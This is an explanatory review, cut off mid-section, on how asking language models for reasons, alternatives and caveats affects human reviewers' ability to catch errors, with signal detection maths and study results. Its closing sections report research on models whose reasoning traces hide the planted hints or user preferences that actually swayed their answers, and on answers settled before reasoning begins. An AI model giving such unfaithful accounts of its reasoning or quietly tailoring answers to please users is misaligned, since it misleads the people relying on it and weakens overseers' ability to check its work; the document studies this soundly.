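# Asking language models for reasons and alternatives to help people check their answers

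## The three techniques and how checking is measured

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to a written request, or prompt. People use these models to draft letters, summarise reports, write code and read contracts. The answers are often good but sometimes wrong, and the wrong ones read just as fluently. Someone therefore has to decide whether to accept, change or reject each answer. This reviewer may be a doctor or lawyer with long training in the subject, or whoever typed the prompt.

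Advice to reviewers mostly covers three techniques: asking the model to justify its answer, asking it for several options, and learning how to read its suggestions and where they tend to fail. All three take little effort to try, and there is some theory about why each should expose mistakes. But whether reviewers then catch more mistakes depends a good deal on how that is measured.

### One request, three prompts

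Suppose a café owner leases an espresso machine for three years and wants to know whether the lease can end early. The contract reads: "Either party may end this agreement on ninety days' written notice, such notice to expire no earlier than the end of the Initial Term." A schedule at the back sets the Initial Term at 36 months. The owner pastes the clause into a chatbot without the schedule, and the chatbot answers that ninety days' notice is enough. That is wrong, because notice can't end the lease before the end of the third year.

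A request for justification might look like this:

> Can I end this lease in the first year? Answer yes or no, then quote the words in the contract that support your answer and explain how they support it.

A careful reply would have to address the second half of the clause. But even a careless reply that quoted only "on ninety days' written notice" would give the owner a passage to check against the page, unlike a bare "yes".

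To get alternatives, the owner could write:

> Give me the two or three most plausible readings of this clause. For each, explain what it would mean for leaving in the first year and what in the contract would settle the matter.

Alternatives can also come from sending the same prompt several times. Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu's *Appropriate reliance on GenAI*, a Microsoft review of about 50 papers, points out that one input can produce different outputs. If three runs give "yes" and two give "no", the owner learns that the answer varies, which a single run would not show. Some systems make these repeated runs internally and show only the final answer, so a reviewer can't tell whether the runs were closely split. *CRAFT* (2026), a paper on explainable AI for mobile networks, describes one such method, called self-consistency, which samples several independent lines of reasoning and takes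 a majority vote.

The third technique concerns how to read the answer:

> Answer the question. Then tell me which parts of your answer you are least sure of, which documents you would need to see, and what I should check myself before acting on it.

A useful reply here would mention that the definition of "Initial Term" is missing. A training session or a product's opening screen can provide the guidance instead of the model. Passi and colleagues advise makers to tell users plainly what a system can and cannot do, and that its outputs vary. They also warn that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right, so the owner should not take the reply to this prompt at face value either.

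### Kinds of explanation

The word "explanation" covers several sorts of text, and much depends on when the model generates them. A reasoning trace is the text that a reasoning model writes before its answer. *CRAFT* sets out the order formally. Given a question x, the model first samples a trace t and then samples the answer y from the question and the trace together:

p(t, y | x) = p(t | x) × p(y | x, t)

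The model produces the trace before the answer, so the trace can influence the answer, but it may not. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) covers cases where the answer is in effect fixed before the trace begins.

Most users never see the trace, and the text a café owner reads under a heading like "thinking" is usually a summary of it. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Thinking*, a different model writes the summary that accompanies an answer from Claude, and many Claude models return no summary unless the developer asks for one. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* describes a similar arrangement, in which OpenAI withholds the raw trace and provides a summary on request. OpenAI's gpt-oss models do give developers the raw trace, but the company's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) tells developers to show end users only a summary, since the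 trace may contain harmful material or confidential instructions.

An after-the-fact explanation is a justification written once the answer is fixed. *Diagnosing Pathological Chain-of-Thought in Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an unusually clear example, a prompt the researchers wrote that stated the correct answer and then asked for "plausible reasoning for this answer". Something similar happens when the owner gets a "yes" and types "why?", and when the first sample prompt asks for the yes or no before the reasons, although a reasoning model may have worked through a trace before giving either. That prompt asks for the contract's words rather than the model's inner reasoning because Anthropic warns that several of its current models may refuse to reproduce their internal reasoning in the answer. Faithfulness is how far a stated reason reflects what actually produced the answer, and researchers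 have to test it on the models themselves.

A two-sided explanation gives evidence for and against the answer. Passi and colleagues call this a "contrastive explanation". For the lease, the ninety days would be evidence for the answer and the Initial Term evidence against it. Unlike asking for alternatives, this gives the reviewer only one answer to accept or reject.

### Overreliance, underreliance and sensitivity

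Overreliance means accepting the model's answer when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. One cause of overreliance is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without enough checking. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) also lists complacency as a cause of overreliance, and it lists a general aversion to algorithms and confidence in one's own ability as causes of underreliance. A count of accepted errors does not by itself show why the reviewer accepted them. Someone who studies a lease for an hour, misreads it, and accepts the model's wrong answer has overrelied without showing automation bias.

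Neither rate means much alone. A reviewer who rejects everything never overrelies, and one who accepts everything never underrelies. Psychologists met the same difficulty decades ago in experiments on perception and memory, and they dealt with it through signal detection theory, which separates two things that a simple score mixes together. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, proposed using the theory for people who oversee AI. Applied to a reviewer, its first quantity is sensitivity, or how well the person tells right answers from wrong ones:

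d′ = z(share of right answers accepted) − z(share of wrong answers accepted)

The function z takes a share and gives the point on the bell curve with that share of the area to its left, measured in standard deviations from the average. A share of 50% gives 0, 84% gives about +1 and 16% gives about −1. A reviewer who accepts 84% of the right answers and 16% of the wrong ones therefore has a d′ of about 2. A reviewer who accepts both at the same rate has a d′ of zero.

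The second quantity is acceptance bias, a general readiness to accept answers, right or wrong. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formula for such a bias, which for a reviewer becomes:

c = −½ × [z(share of right answers accepted) + z(share of wrong answers accepted)]

A negative c means a lean towards accepting, and a positive c a lean towards rejecting.

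A memory test in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science shows why the separation matters. One person recognises 84% of the faces seen earlier and mistakes 16% of new ones for old, scoring 84% correct overall. Another recognises 98% of the old faces but also mistakes half of the new ones for old, and scores 74%. Yet d′ is 2.0 for both, because they differ only in how readily they answer "old".

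Papers differ in how they label the cells. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) count following right advice as a hit. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) instead counts correcting an error as a hit. Switching between the two leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so readers comparing papers have to check which convention each one uses.

### An invented example with 100 answers

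In a hypothetical example, a reviewer checks 100 answers, 80 right and 20 wrong. Without explanations, the reviewer accepts 64 of the right answers and 10 of the wrong ones. With explanations, the reviewer accepts 76 of the right answers and 16 of the wrong ones.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 80) | 64 (80%) | 76 (95%) |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | 10 (50%) | 16 (80%) |
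| Errors caught | 10 | 4 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 74 | 80 |
| Sensitivity, d′ | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Acceptance bias, c | −0.42 | −1.24 |

The explanations raised accuracy, the share of decisions to accept or reject that were correct, from 74% to 80%, but the reviewer caught far fewer errors. Sensitivity changed by only 0.04, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure because there were only 20 wrong answers. The change was in acceptance bias. The explanations made the reviewer more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong, and this raised accuracy because most answers were right. The reviewer would also have scored 80% by accepting all 100 answers unread.

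If the same reviewer, with the same acceptance rates, takes a test in which 50 answers are right and 50 are wrong, explanations lower accuracy. Without them, the reviewer accepts 40 of the right answers and rejects 25 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 65%. With them, the reviewer accepts 47.5 of the right answers and rejects 10 of the wrong ones, for an accuracy of 57.5%. A study using this test would find that explanations hurt, even though the explanations and the reviewer's habits haven't changed. At these acceptance rates, explanations raise accuracy when less than a third of the answers are wrong and lower it when more than a third are.

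The arithmetic assumes that acceptance rates stay the same as errors become more common. People may grow warier if they notice the errors, so it would be a mistake to apply a result from one error rate mechanically to another. But error rates do differ this much between experiments. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) had 295 people judge whether 80 faces were real or synthetic, alongside guidance that was correct only half of the time. In the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues analysed, the AI was right in 77% of cases. Guidance that is wrong half the time gives researchers many more chances to observe overreliance, but the resulting accuracy figures do not describe work with a model that errs one time in twenty.

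A shift in bias with little change in accuracy also appears in real data. Benk and Miller had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. Some worked alone, and others saw a recommendation from GPT-4 that was correct 70% of the time, with or without an explanation and cues about uncertainty. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups. But compared with people who worked alone, c was 0.19 lower for those who saw only a recommendation and 0.34 lower for those who saw a recommendation plus explanation. A hit meant spotting a theme, so the lower c shows that people needed less evidence to say a theme was present, which is similar but not identical to acceptance bias.

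The stakes determine how much acceptance bias is too much. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* gives a formula for the best threshold, under which a reviewer should demand stronger evidence before calling something an error when errors are rare, and weaker evidence when missing one would do serious harm. On that view, overreliance means using a threshold that is too lenient for the stakes. In the 100-answer example, explanations spare the reviewer 12 needless rejections but let through 6 more errors, so they are worth having only if an accepted error does less than twice as much harm as a needless rejection. For the café owner, a needless rejection might mean an email to a solicitor, while an accepted error could mean paying rent for two more years on a machine nobody uses.

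### What the studies report

Many studies do not publish enough data for this kind of calculation. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments chosen because they measured appropriate reliance, which broadly means accepting good advice and rejecting bad. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, 13 reported overreliance and only 8 reported underreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) finds that some researchers report the two rates separately, while others add them, take their ratio or plot them on two axes. It also finds that some use neither rate and measure only whether the person and AI together do better than the person alone.

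Definitions of overreliance also vary. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people first answered by themselves, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own. Many researchers who use this two-step design count overreliance only when someone abandons a right answer for a wrong one. If the person and the AI make the same mistake from the start, the simple definition counts it as an accepted error. The two-step definition does not count it because, as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes, initial agreement doesn't show whether the person relied on the AI. The two-step definition also doesn't cover the common situation in which someone, like the café owner, has no first answer.

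A rate can look small because its denominator is broad. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of teams answering questions with AI help, found underreliance in 3.9% of the opportunities for help and overreliance in 1.7% of the cases where the humans were right at first. The second denominator includes cases where the AI was also right. When the AIs agreed on a wrong answer, the overreliance rate rose above 10%.

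The first-answer design may also bias results towards underreliance, since people tend to stick with what they have already written down. Berger and colleagues found that people who disagreed with the AI adopted its answer in only 34% of the cases where it was right, and kept their own correct answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong. By the formulas above, those pooled rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a clear bias towards rejecting the AI's answer. With an AI more accurate than they were, people would have done better by accepting its answers more often.

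Some researchers object to grading reliance by outcomes at all. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) argues that the usual definition of appropriate reliance lacks a statistical basis and can lead to contradictions, and it separates how often people follow the AI from how well they can tell one case from another. Passi and colleagues quote an example in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. It is sensible for that person to follow the AI even on the rare occasion when it fails, but grading by outcomes would count that occasion as overreliance. They add that most studies treat an answer as wholly right or wholly wrong, which fits quiz questions better than contracts, where an answer can be partly right. The chatbot was correct that the owner must give ninety days' notice, so an owner who keeps that part and changes the date has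 accepted only some of the answer.

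## Theories of when explanations and alternatives should help

Before chatbots became common, most research on AI explanations concerned classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a few categories, such as reviews into positive and negative. Researchers hoped that people who saw the reasons for an answer would notice bad reasons and reject the answer. Experiments mostly failed to show this, and researchers developed several theories while trying to explain why.

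### Agreement with right and wrong advice

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in the studies where explanations had seemed to help, the AI was much more accurate than the people it advised, so anything that made people follow its advice more often would have raised their scores. In one study of fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 51% of the time, the AI alone 87%, and people with the AI's help 75%.

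Bansal and colleagues chose questions on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Their 1,626 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. Some participants saw its answer and its confidence. Others also saw an explanation, either highlighted words for the reviews or a short written argument for the logic questions.

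On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone, 89% when they saw the AI's answer and confidence, and 88% when they also saw an explanation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's answer helped people when the AI was right and hurt them when it was wrong, much like the change in acceptance bias in the invented example with 100 answers. On the book reviews, however, people who saw explanations did about 5% better on the AI's errors than people who saw only its confidence, perhaps because most people could spot those errors anyway.

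The explanations for the logic questions are the most similar of the three to a chatbot's written reasons. One of the researchers wrote arguments for the wrong options, matching the tone and length of the explanations in a test-preparation book. Participants who were shown a wrong answer therefore also saw a plausible argument for it.

### Verifiability

Fok and Weld (2023) argued in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person check whether the answer is correct. Describing how the AI reached the answer usually doesn't do this.

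In their main example, an AI says that a maze has a route from the entrance to the exit. Someone given only that answer must solve the maze or trust the AI. If the AI also draws the route, the person can trace it, and an unbroken route proves the answer. Some calculations work the same way. Finding two factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply 89 by 97 to check the answer.

When an AI forecasts that a defendant will commit another crime, it can list the facts that counted most, such as age. But a person who agrees that age matters still can't tell whether the forecast is right, because the outcome depends partly on things that aren't in the file.

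An explanation's format matters less than whether a person can use it to check the answer. Fok and Weld compare two highlighted passages. The first is a sentence from a trusted source giving Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm, which is enough to verify an answer about where he was born. The second is the opening of a film review, which praises the special effects. The review ends by calling the film terrible, so someone who reads only the highlight will misjudge the reviewer's opinion.

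The café owner's request for a quotation from the lease falls between the two, because other words in the contract may limit even a genuine quotation. Similarly, a route through the maze that crosses a wall is a bad explanation, but the answer could still be yes because another route may exist.

Fok and Weld also apply their theory to alternatives. Suppose a maze has three exits and the question is which one is closest. Drawing the route to the AI's chosen exit doesn't help much, because the other two might be closer. They predict that drawing the shortest route to each exit would help, because a person could then compare the three, though the person would still have to trust that each route was the shortest one to its exit.

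On this view, faithfulness matters little for a single decision. An after-the-fact explanation that misdescribes how the model reached its answer can still help if the reviewer can check it, and a perfectly faithful printout of the model's internal numbers wouldn't help most people.

As evidence, Fok and Weld listed 29 results from earlier experiments and looked for cases where a person and an AI together did better than either alone. They judged that the explanations let people verify the AI's answer in five, and all five showed this gain. Two of the five involved interactive exchanges with a language model. Of the other 24, three showed a gain, but people in those studies also achieved one without explanations. This is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance would be, because Fok and Weld sorted the experiments themselves after the results were published.

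People can also catch an AI's error without reaching the right decision, because a person who rejects a wrong answer still has to find the right one. Fok and Weld imagine two people, Avery and Blake, who sort pictures into 1,000 categories and are right 80% and 50% of the time on their own. Their AI is right 10% of the time, but its explanations let both of them recognise every error. With the AI's help, Avery is right 82% of the time and Blake 55%.

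### The cost of checking

A reviewer who could check an answer may choose not to. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, proposed that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, often unconsciously. They predicted that explanations would reduce overreliance when checking the explanation takes much less effort than doing the task, and would make no difference otherwise.

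The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 online workers. Each maze had four exits, only one of them correct, and was easy (10 × 10), medium (25 × 25) or hard (50 × 50). They scripted the AI's suggestions so that 80% were right. In the first study, half of the 340 participants saw only the suggested exit, and the other half also saw the route highlighted. When the suggestion was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall. The second study replaced the highlight with written directions such as "left, up, right", and the fourth varied the bonus for each correct maze from 1 cent to 50 cents.

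The table shows Vasconcelos and colleagues' estimates of how much each change reduced overreliance. The estimates are on the scale of their statistical model, where zero means no difference. Under that model, there is a 95% probability that the true value lies within the range.

| Change | Mazes | Reduction in overreliance | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion only → highlighted route | Easy | 0.16 | −1.68 to 2.17 |
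| Suggestion only → highlighted route | Medium | 0.92 | −0.31 to 2.08 |
| Suggestion only → highlighted route | Hard | 1.74 | 0.89 to 2.76 |
| Written directions → highlighted route | Medium | 1.63 | 0.56 to 2.78 |
| Written directions → highlighted route | Hard | 1.63 | 0.69 to 2.57 |
| 1-cent bonus → 50-cent bonus | Hard | 0.93 | 0.41 to 1.46 |

Compared with a suggestion alone, the highlighted route clearly helped only in the hard mazes. Written directions did no better than no explanation, presumably because they took so much work to follow on the maze. In a small third study, the highlight turned blue after crossing a wall, and the 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the wrong suggestions. In the fifth study, people could give up part of their pay to get an explanation, and they gave up about 19 more credits out of 100 for a highlighted route than for written directions.

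The setting favoured explanations, because every wrong suggestion came with a flaw that anyone could see. A language model can argue for a wrong answer without making such an obvious mistake. Vasconcelos and colleagues also report first trying similar studies with questions about Wikipedia passages, where the effects looked small and they stopped early. They think the version meant to be hard, with five paragraphs instead of one, was still too easy, since many participants said they had just skimmed the text for the answer.

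The maze studies suggest that Bansal and colleagues' tasks gave explanations little chance to help. Reading a beer review takes seconds, so an explanation can't save much effort. The logic questions were harder, but following the written argument was hard too. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* (2023), the maze researchers saw this pattern across earlier work, where either people could easily do the tasks themselves or the explanations were as complex as the tasks.

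The cost-benefit account gives a good reason why explanations failed to help, but it doesn't explain why they made people accept more wrong answers. It predicts no change in overreliance if an explanation saves no effort. Bansal and colleagues found an increase, which suggests that explanations can also persuade people who don't check them.

In *You Can Only Verify When You Know the Answer*, Zhang, Buchner and colleagues (2024) asked 200 people to read short biographies and choose among five professions, such as surgeon and physician. They measured a biography's difficulty by how much people disagreed about it without AI help. Highlighting the words that had most influenced the AI reduced agreement with its wrong answers on easy biographies, but the benefit disappeared as the biographies got harder. However, when the researchers grouped the biographies by difficulty, the differences within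 each group were not statistically significant.

A hard maze and a hard biography are hard for different reasons, so this result need not contradict the maze result. A hard maze takes a long time to solve, but it has one answer, and a drawn route makes that answer easy to confirm. A hard biography takes no longer to read than an easy one. It is hard because it fits two professions equally well, and highlighting a few words doesn't settle which is right. An explanation may therefore help a lot with a long contract whose terms are clear, but very little with a short clause that lawyers interpret differently.

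### A break-even calculation

Some invented numbers show what the cost-benefit account implies for a reviewer. If e is the share of answers that are wrong, q the chance that a check catches an error and L the loss from an error that gets through, then one check is worth:

value of a check = e × q × L

Suppose 5% of a model's answers are wrong, a check has a 60% chance of catching an error, and each uncaught error causes a loss of 100. A check is then worth 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3. If the model improves and only 1% of its answers are wrong, the same check is worth 0.6. If each check takes a reviewer time and effort worth 2, checking is worthwhile before the improvement but not after it. The break-even error rate is about 3.3%.

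An explanation can change this in several ways:

| Effect of the explanation | Cost of a check | Chance of catching an error | Net gain at 5% errors | Net gain at 1% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 60% | 1.0 | −1.4 |
| Makes checking cheaper | 0.5 | 60% | 2.5 | 0.1 |
| Makes errors easier to see | 2 | 90% | 2.5 | −1.1 |
| Makes errors look plausible | 2 | 40% | 0 | −1.6 |

At a 5% error rate, the quicker check and the more accurate check are equally worthwhile, but at 1% only the quicker one is worth doing. Even if the slower check caught every error, it would be worth only 1, which is less than the value of the time it takes. Explanations from a very accurate model are therefore worth using only if they save the reviewer time.

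Checking can also lead people to reject right answers. If a reviewer rejects 2% of right answers and each of these rejections loses 10 units of value, the average value of a check falls by about 0.2 units. This reduction is minor at a 5% error rate, but at 1% it is a third of the check's value.

The calculation also shows why it can be sensible to check less as models improve. Out of 1,000 answers from the first model, 50 are wrong and the reviewer catches 30, so 20 errors get through. The second model makes 10 errors, and a reviewer who no longer checks lets all 10 through. The reviewer now catches none of the errors instead of 60%, but half as many get through. Fok and Weld would call this appropriate, because they too object to judging reliance by outcomes.

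The reviewer should keep checking if the stakes are higher. With a loss of 1,000 per error, a check at a 1% error rate is worth 6. Reviewers may also check too little when someone else bears the loss. An employee paid by the number of documents approved has little reason to look for rare errors, even when the employer would pay for the time. Few reviewers know a model's error rate on their own questions, so they may stop checking too early.

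Learning where a model tends to fail can change which answers are worth checking, even if the model stays the same. Fok and Weld give the example of photographers who trust a camera's automatic exposure except in snow, where they know it often fails. Suppose the model with a 1% error rate makes 80% of its errors on one recognisable tenth of its answers, perhaps those that depend on a missing document. The error rate in that tenth is 8%, so a check there is worth 4.8, while a check on any other answer is worth about 0.13. A reviewer who knows this can check only the 100 answers in that tenth, out of 1,000, and expect to catch nearly five of the ten errors.

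### Considering the opposite

These two theories mostly concern reasons for the model's answer. Research in psychology also gives reason to expect that arguments against the answer would help. In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) proposed that several biases come from people failing to consider possibilities that conflict with their current beliefs, an idea they trace to Francis Bacon. They expected that prompting people to consider the opposite would reduce bias. They tested this in two experiments, one on how people take in new evidence about social issues and one on how people test their impressions of someone's personality.

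Later researchers applied the idea to anchoring, the tendency of people's judgements to move towards a number or suggestion they see first. In *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (2000), Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer tested this with experts in a real-world setting and found that those who listed arguments against a suggested value were less influenced by it. They argue that an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and that looking for objections brings other facts to mind.

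This suggests that a reviewer should ask why an answer might be wrong before accepting it. But the experts came up with their own objections, and reading a model's objections may not have the same effect. Objections can also make people doubt right answers. They improve sensitivity only if objections to wrong answers tend to be more convincing than objections to right ones, which is uncertain when the same model writes both.

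Bansal and colleagues similarly showed some participants explanations for the AI's top two answers, and showed others the second explanation only when the AI's confidence was low. The second method made people less likely to agree with the AI when it was unsure, but it didn't significantly improve their accuracy. One possible reason is that people who doubted the AI still had to work out the answer, which was also Avery and Blake's problem.

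### Evidence without a recommendation

Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, went further and proposed that AI tools should often give no recommendation. Miller describes two friends with excellent judgement. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk which they would prefer, three of more than 100 people chose Bluster. People may not prefer what helps them, however, and Miller also cites an experiment in which the methods that best reduced overreliance were the ones participants liked least.

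Miller calls the Prudence approach evaluative AI, and sketches a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that narrows seven possible diagnoses to three without choosing between them. The doctor picks one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. The tool then shows that the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding support that diagnosis, while its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour count against it. The doctor can do the same for the other two before deciding.

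Unlike a two-sided explanation, this approach doesn't start from the AI's answer. It also differs from what Miller calls a contrastive explanation, which argues for the AI's answer and against the rest. Passi and colleagues use that term differently.

The case for evaluative AI rests partly on research into how experts decide. Miller cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions quickly settled on an idea and then looked for evidence against it. If that holds for reviewers, the café owner might do better to propose one reading of the lease and ask which clauses contradict it than to ask for every possible reading.

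Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested the proposal in two experiments. Online workers judged whether the price of a house was low, medium or high. One group saw the AI's prediction and the evidence for it, a second saw that evidence without the prediction, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three price ranges, also without a prediction. The researchers measured the evidence from each feature of a house, x, for each price range, h:

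weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose that 60% of expensive houses have a fireplace, compared with 20% of other houses. A fireplace has a weight of log(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1, in favour of a high price. Having no fireplace has a weight of log(0.4/0.8), or about −0.7, which counts against a high price. The tool can add the weights of different features if it treats them as independent.

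People who saw the evidence for all three price ranges made more accurate decisions than either other group. They also overrelied less than people who saw a recommendation, though they underrelied slightly more. This is encouraging, but the weights came from a statistical model of real house sales, and a language model that lists points for and against an answer has no such formula for weighing them. Readers can easily take three weak points as stronger evidence than one decisive point. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that uses the same kind of weights for images of skin cancer.

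Miller accepts that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing evidence takes more effort than accepting a recommendation. Miller intends the proposal for rare, important decisions that leave time to think. It would make little sense, by the break-even calculation, for someone approving hundreds of routine answers a day.

### How lists can mislead

A list of alternatives can hide a mistake if the right answer isn't on it, so asking for one may not be as simple a way to consider the opposite as it seems. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein studied this problem in *Fault Trees* (first published in 1978). A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. For a coffee machine that won't heat up, the branches might be the power supply, the heating element and the thermostat. People were "quite insensitive" to what the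 researchers had left out of a tree. They also judged a branch more important when the researchers split it into two.

A list of answers from a language model could have both effects. Suppose the chatbot gives the café owner three readings of the lease, and all three overlook the Initial Term. The list looks thorough, so the owner may feel less need to read the schedule than after a single answer. If two of the readings are versions of the same mistake, such as ninety days from today and ninety days from the next invoice, the owner may also overestimate the chance that the lease allows leaving early.

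The order of a list may matter too. Bansal and colleagues suspected that their participants had anchored on the AI's answer, which appeared before they had tried the question themselves. On the review tasks, where the answer appeared over the buttons, participants more often described using it as a starting point. On the logic questions, where it appeared in a separate panel, more of them used it to check an answer they had already reached. It is an extrapolation from these findings to say that people would also anchor on the first item of a list. Miller raises a related worry that showing a probability beside each option could make people fixate on the most likely one. Presenting a few likely options without probabilities might avoid this, but one option would still have to be listed first.

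A list also takes longer to check. A reviewer with time to check only one option will probably choose the first, so the list works much like a single recommendation. Even a reviewer who checks every option can't always be sure the list is complete. In the maze, anyone can count the three exits and see that each has a route, but the café owner has no way to count the possible readings of a lease.

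## Tests of the models' reasons and alternatives

Even a perfectly attentive reviewer can't tell from an explanation what it leaves out, or spot an error by comparing options that all repeat it. It is therefore worth testing how much a model's reasons and alternatives reveal, separately from how people read them. Researchers do this by changing part of the prompt or reasoning, or by running the same prompt many times.

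### Reasoning before the answer and justifying it afterwards

A reasoning trace comes before the answer, so it could have influenced the answer, unlike an explanation written afterwards. But this order doesn't show when the model settled on its answer. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence and made it answer immediately. This gave them a series of provisional answers, starting with the one the model produced without any reasoning.

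Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, changed its provisional answer in only 32% of cases. After the last change, it wrote another 760 tokens (words or parts of words) on average. The 32% is an average across tasks. The model almost never changed its answer when it had to pick a software tool, but it did so at least once on about half of the multiple-choice questions.

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* found signs of the answer even earlier, in the model's internal activity just before the reasoning began. A simple statistical test trained on that activity predicted the final answer on most tasks with a score above 0.9, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Altering the activity often flipped the answer, so the early signal helped to produce it.

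A model's reasoning may have tested its answer even if the answer didn't change, as when someone guesses a total and then adds up the figures. But a reviewer can't tell from reading the reasoning whether its steps could have changed the answer.

### Planting a hint

Researchers can't directly compare a model's stated reasons with the real ones, because nobody has a readable record of everything that produced its answer. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) describes the existing measures of faithfulness as proxies. For one common proxy, researchers plant a cause in the prompt and check whether the model's explanation mentions it.

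Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added misleading features to prompts, such as an answer attributed to an authority. Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that these features systematically influenced the models' answers, but that the explanations did not mention them.

Young's own version starts with a multiple-choice question. The model answers it once without help and once with a hint pointing to a wrong option, for example a remark that a Stanford professor favours that option. If the answer switches to the hinted option, Young counts the hint as the cause. Another model then judges whether the trace acknowledges the hint:

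faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switched answers

Chen and colleagues (2025) had used the same kinds of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Young reports that they found faithfulness rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. Larger models were not clearly more faithful.

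DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test, nearly twice the earlier figure. Young's hints were more explicit, and the judging differed too. In *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young scored the same 10,276 switched answers in several ways. In a strict method, Claude Sonnet 4 checked whether the trace gave the hint as a reason for the answer. A more lenient method accepted any trace with a matching phrase, such as "the professor suggested", and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

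| Hint | Strict judge | Lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor favours this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A data tag lists this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated marker expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |
| All hints | 69.7% | 82.6% |

When the hint was a professor's opinion, almost every trace mentioned the professor, but only about half clearly relied on that opinion. A faithfulness rate therefore means little without the judge's standard, and the rise from 39% to 74.8% does not show progress.

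Most reviewers see the answer but not the trace. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young took 10,506 cases in which a model had followed a hint to a wrong answer, and searched both the answer and the trace for words connected with the hint. Only the trace contained such words in 55.4% of cases, and neither text did in 11.8%, so someone reading just the answers would have seen the hint mentioned in about a third. Models differed widely. None of the 819 answers from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b mentioned the hint, although 93% of its traces did. Keyword searching is crude and misses paraphrases, but it would have to miss a great many to explain a gap that large.

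### Newer models and less obvious hints

Anthropic said in its reports on some of its recent models that this kind of test no longer worked, because the models had largely stopped using the hints. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work*, a 2026 post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, disputes this. For the post, an automated research system ran the test on 30 models, including Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 and several Gemini models. All of them still followed hints, though less often when the hint was wrong.

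All 30 were also more faithful when the hint they followed was wrong, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. This helps a reviewer, since wrong hints cause the errors. The median gap fell to 19 points when the post's author removed questions that the model could sometimes answer correctly without a hint.

GPT-5.6 models were an exception to these better results. They followed wrong hints relatively often and rarely mentioned them, whereas GPT-5 had been fairly faithful. However, the GPT, Gemini and newest Claude models provide only summaries of their reasoning, and a summary may have left out a mention of the hint. The post also failed to reproduce the 2025 results for DeepSeek-R1. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the grader, R1's traces were rated far more faithful than Chen and colleagues had reported, but with the older Claude 3 Opus grading the same traces, the figure was close to theirs.

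Planted hints are usually easy to see, unlike many things that might sway a model in ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models signs of what the user would like to hear. One scenario concerned a county vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The user's political leaning appeared either in a plain summary or in raw material such as emails and browsing history. This information came either in the user's message or through a software tool that the model appeared to have called.

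The researchers then counted answers that followed the preference without any statement in the trace that the model was tailoring its answer:

unrecorded tailoring = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those whose trace records the tailoring)

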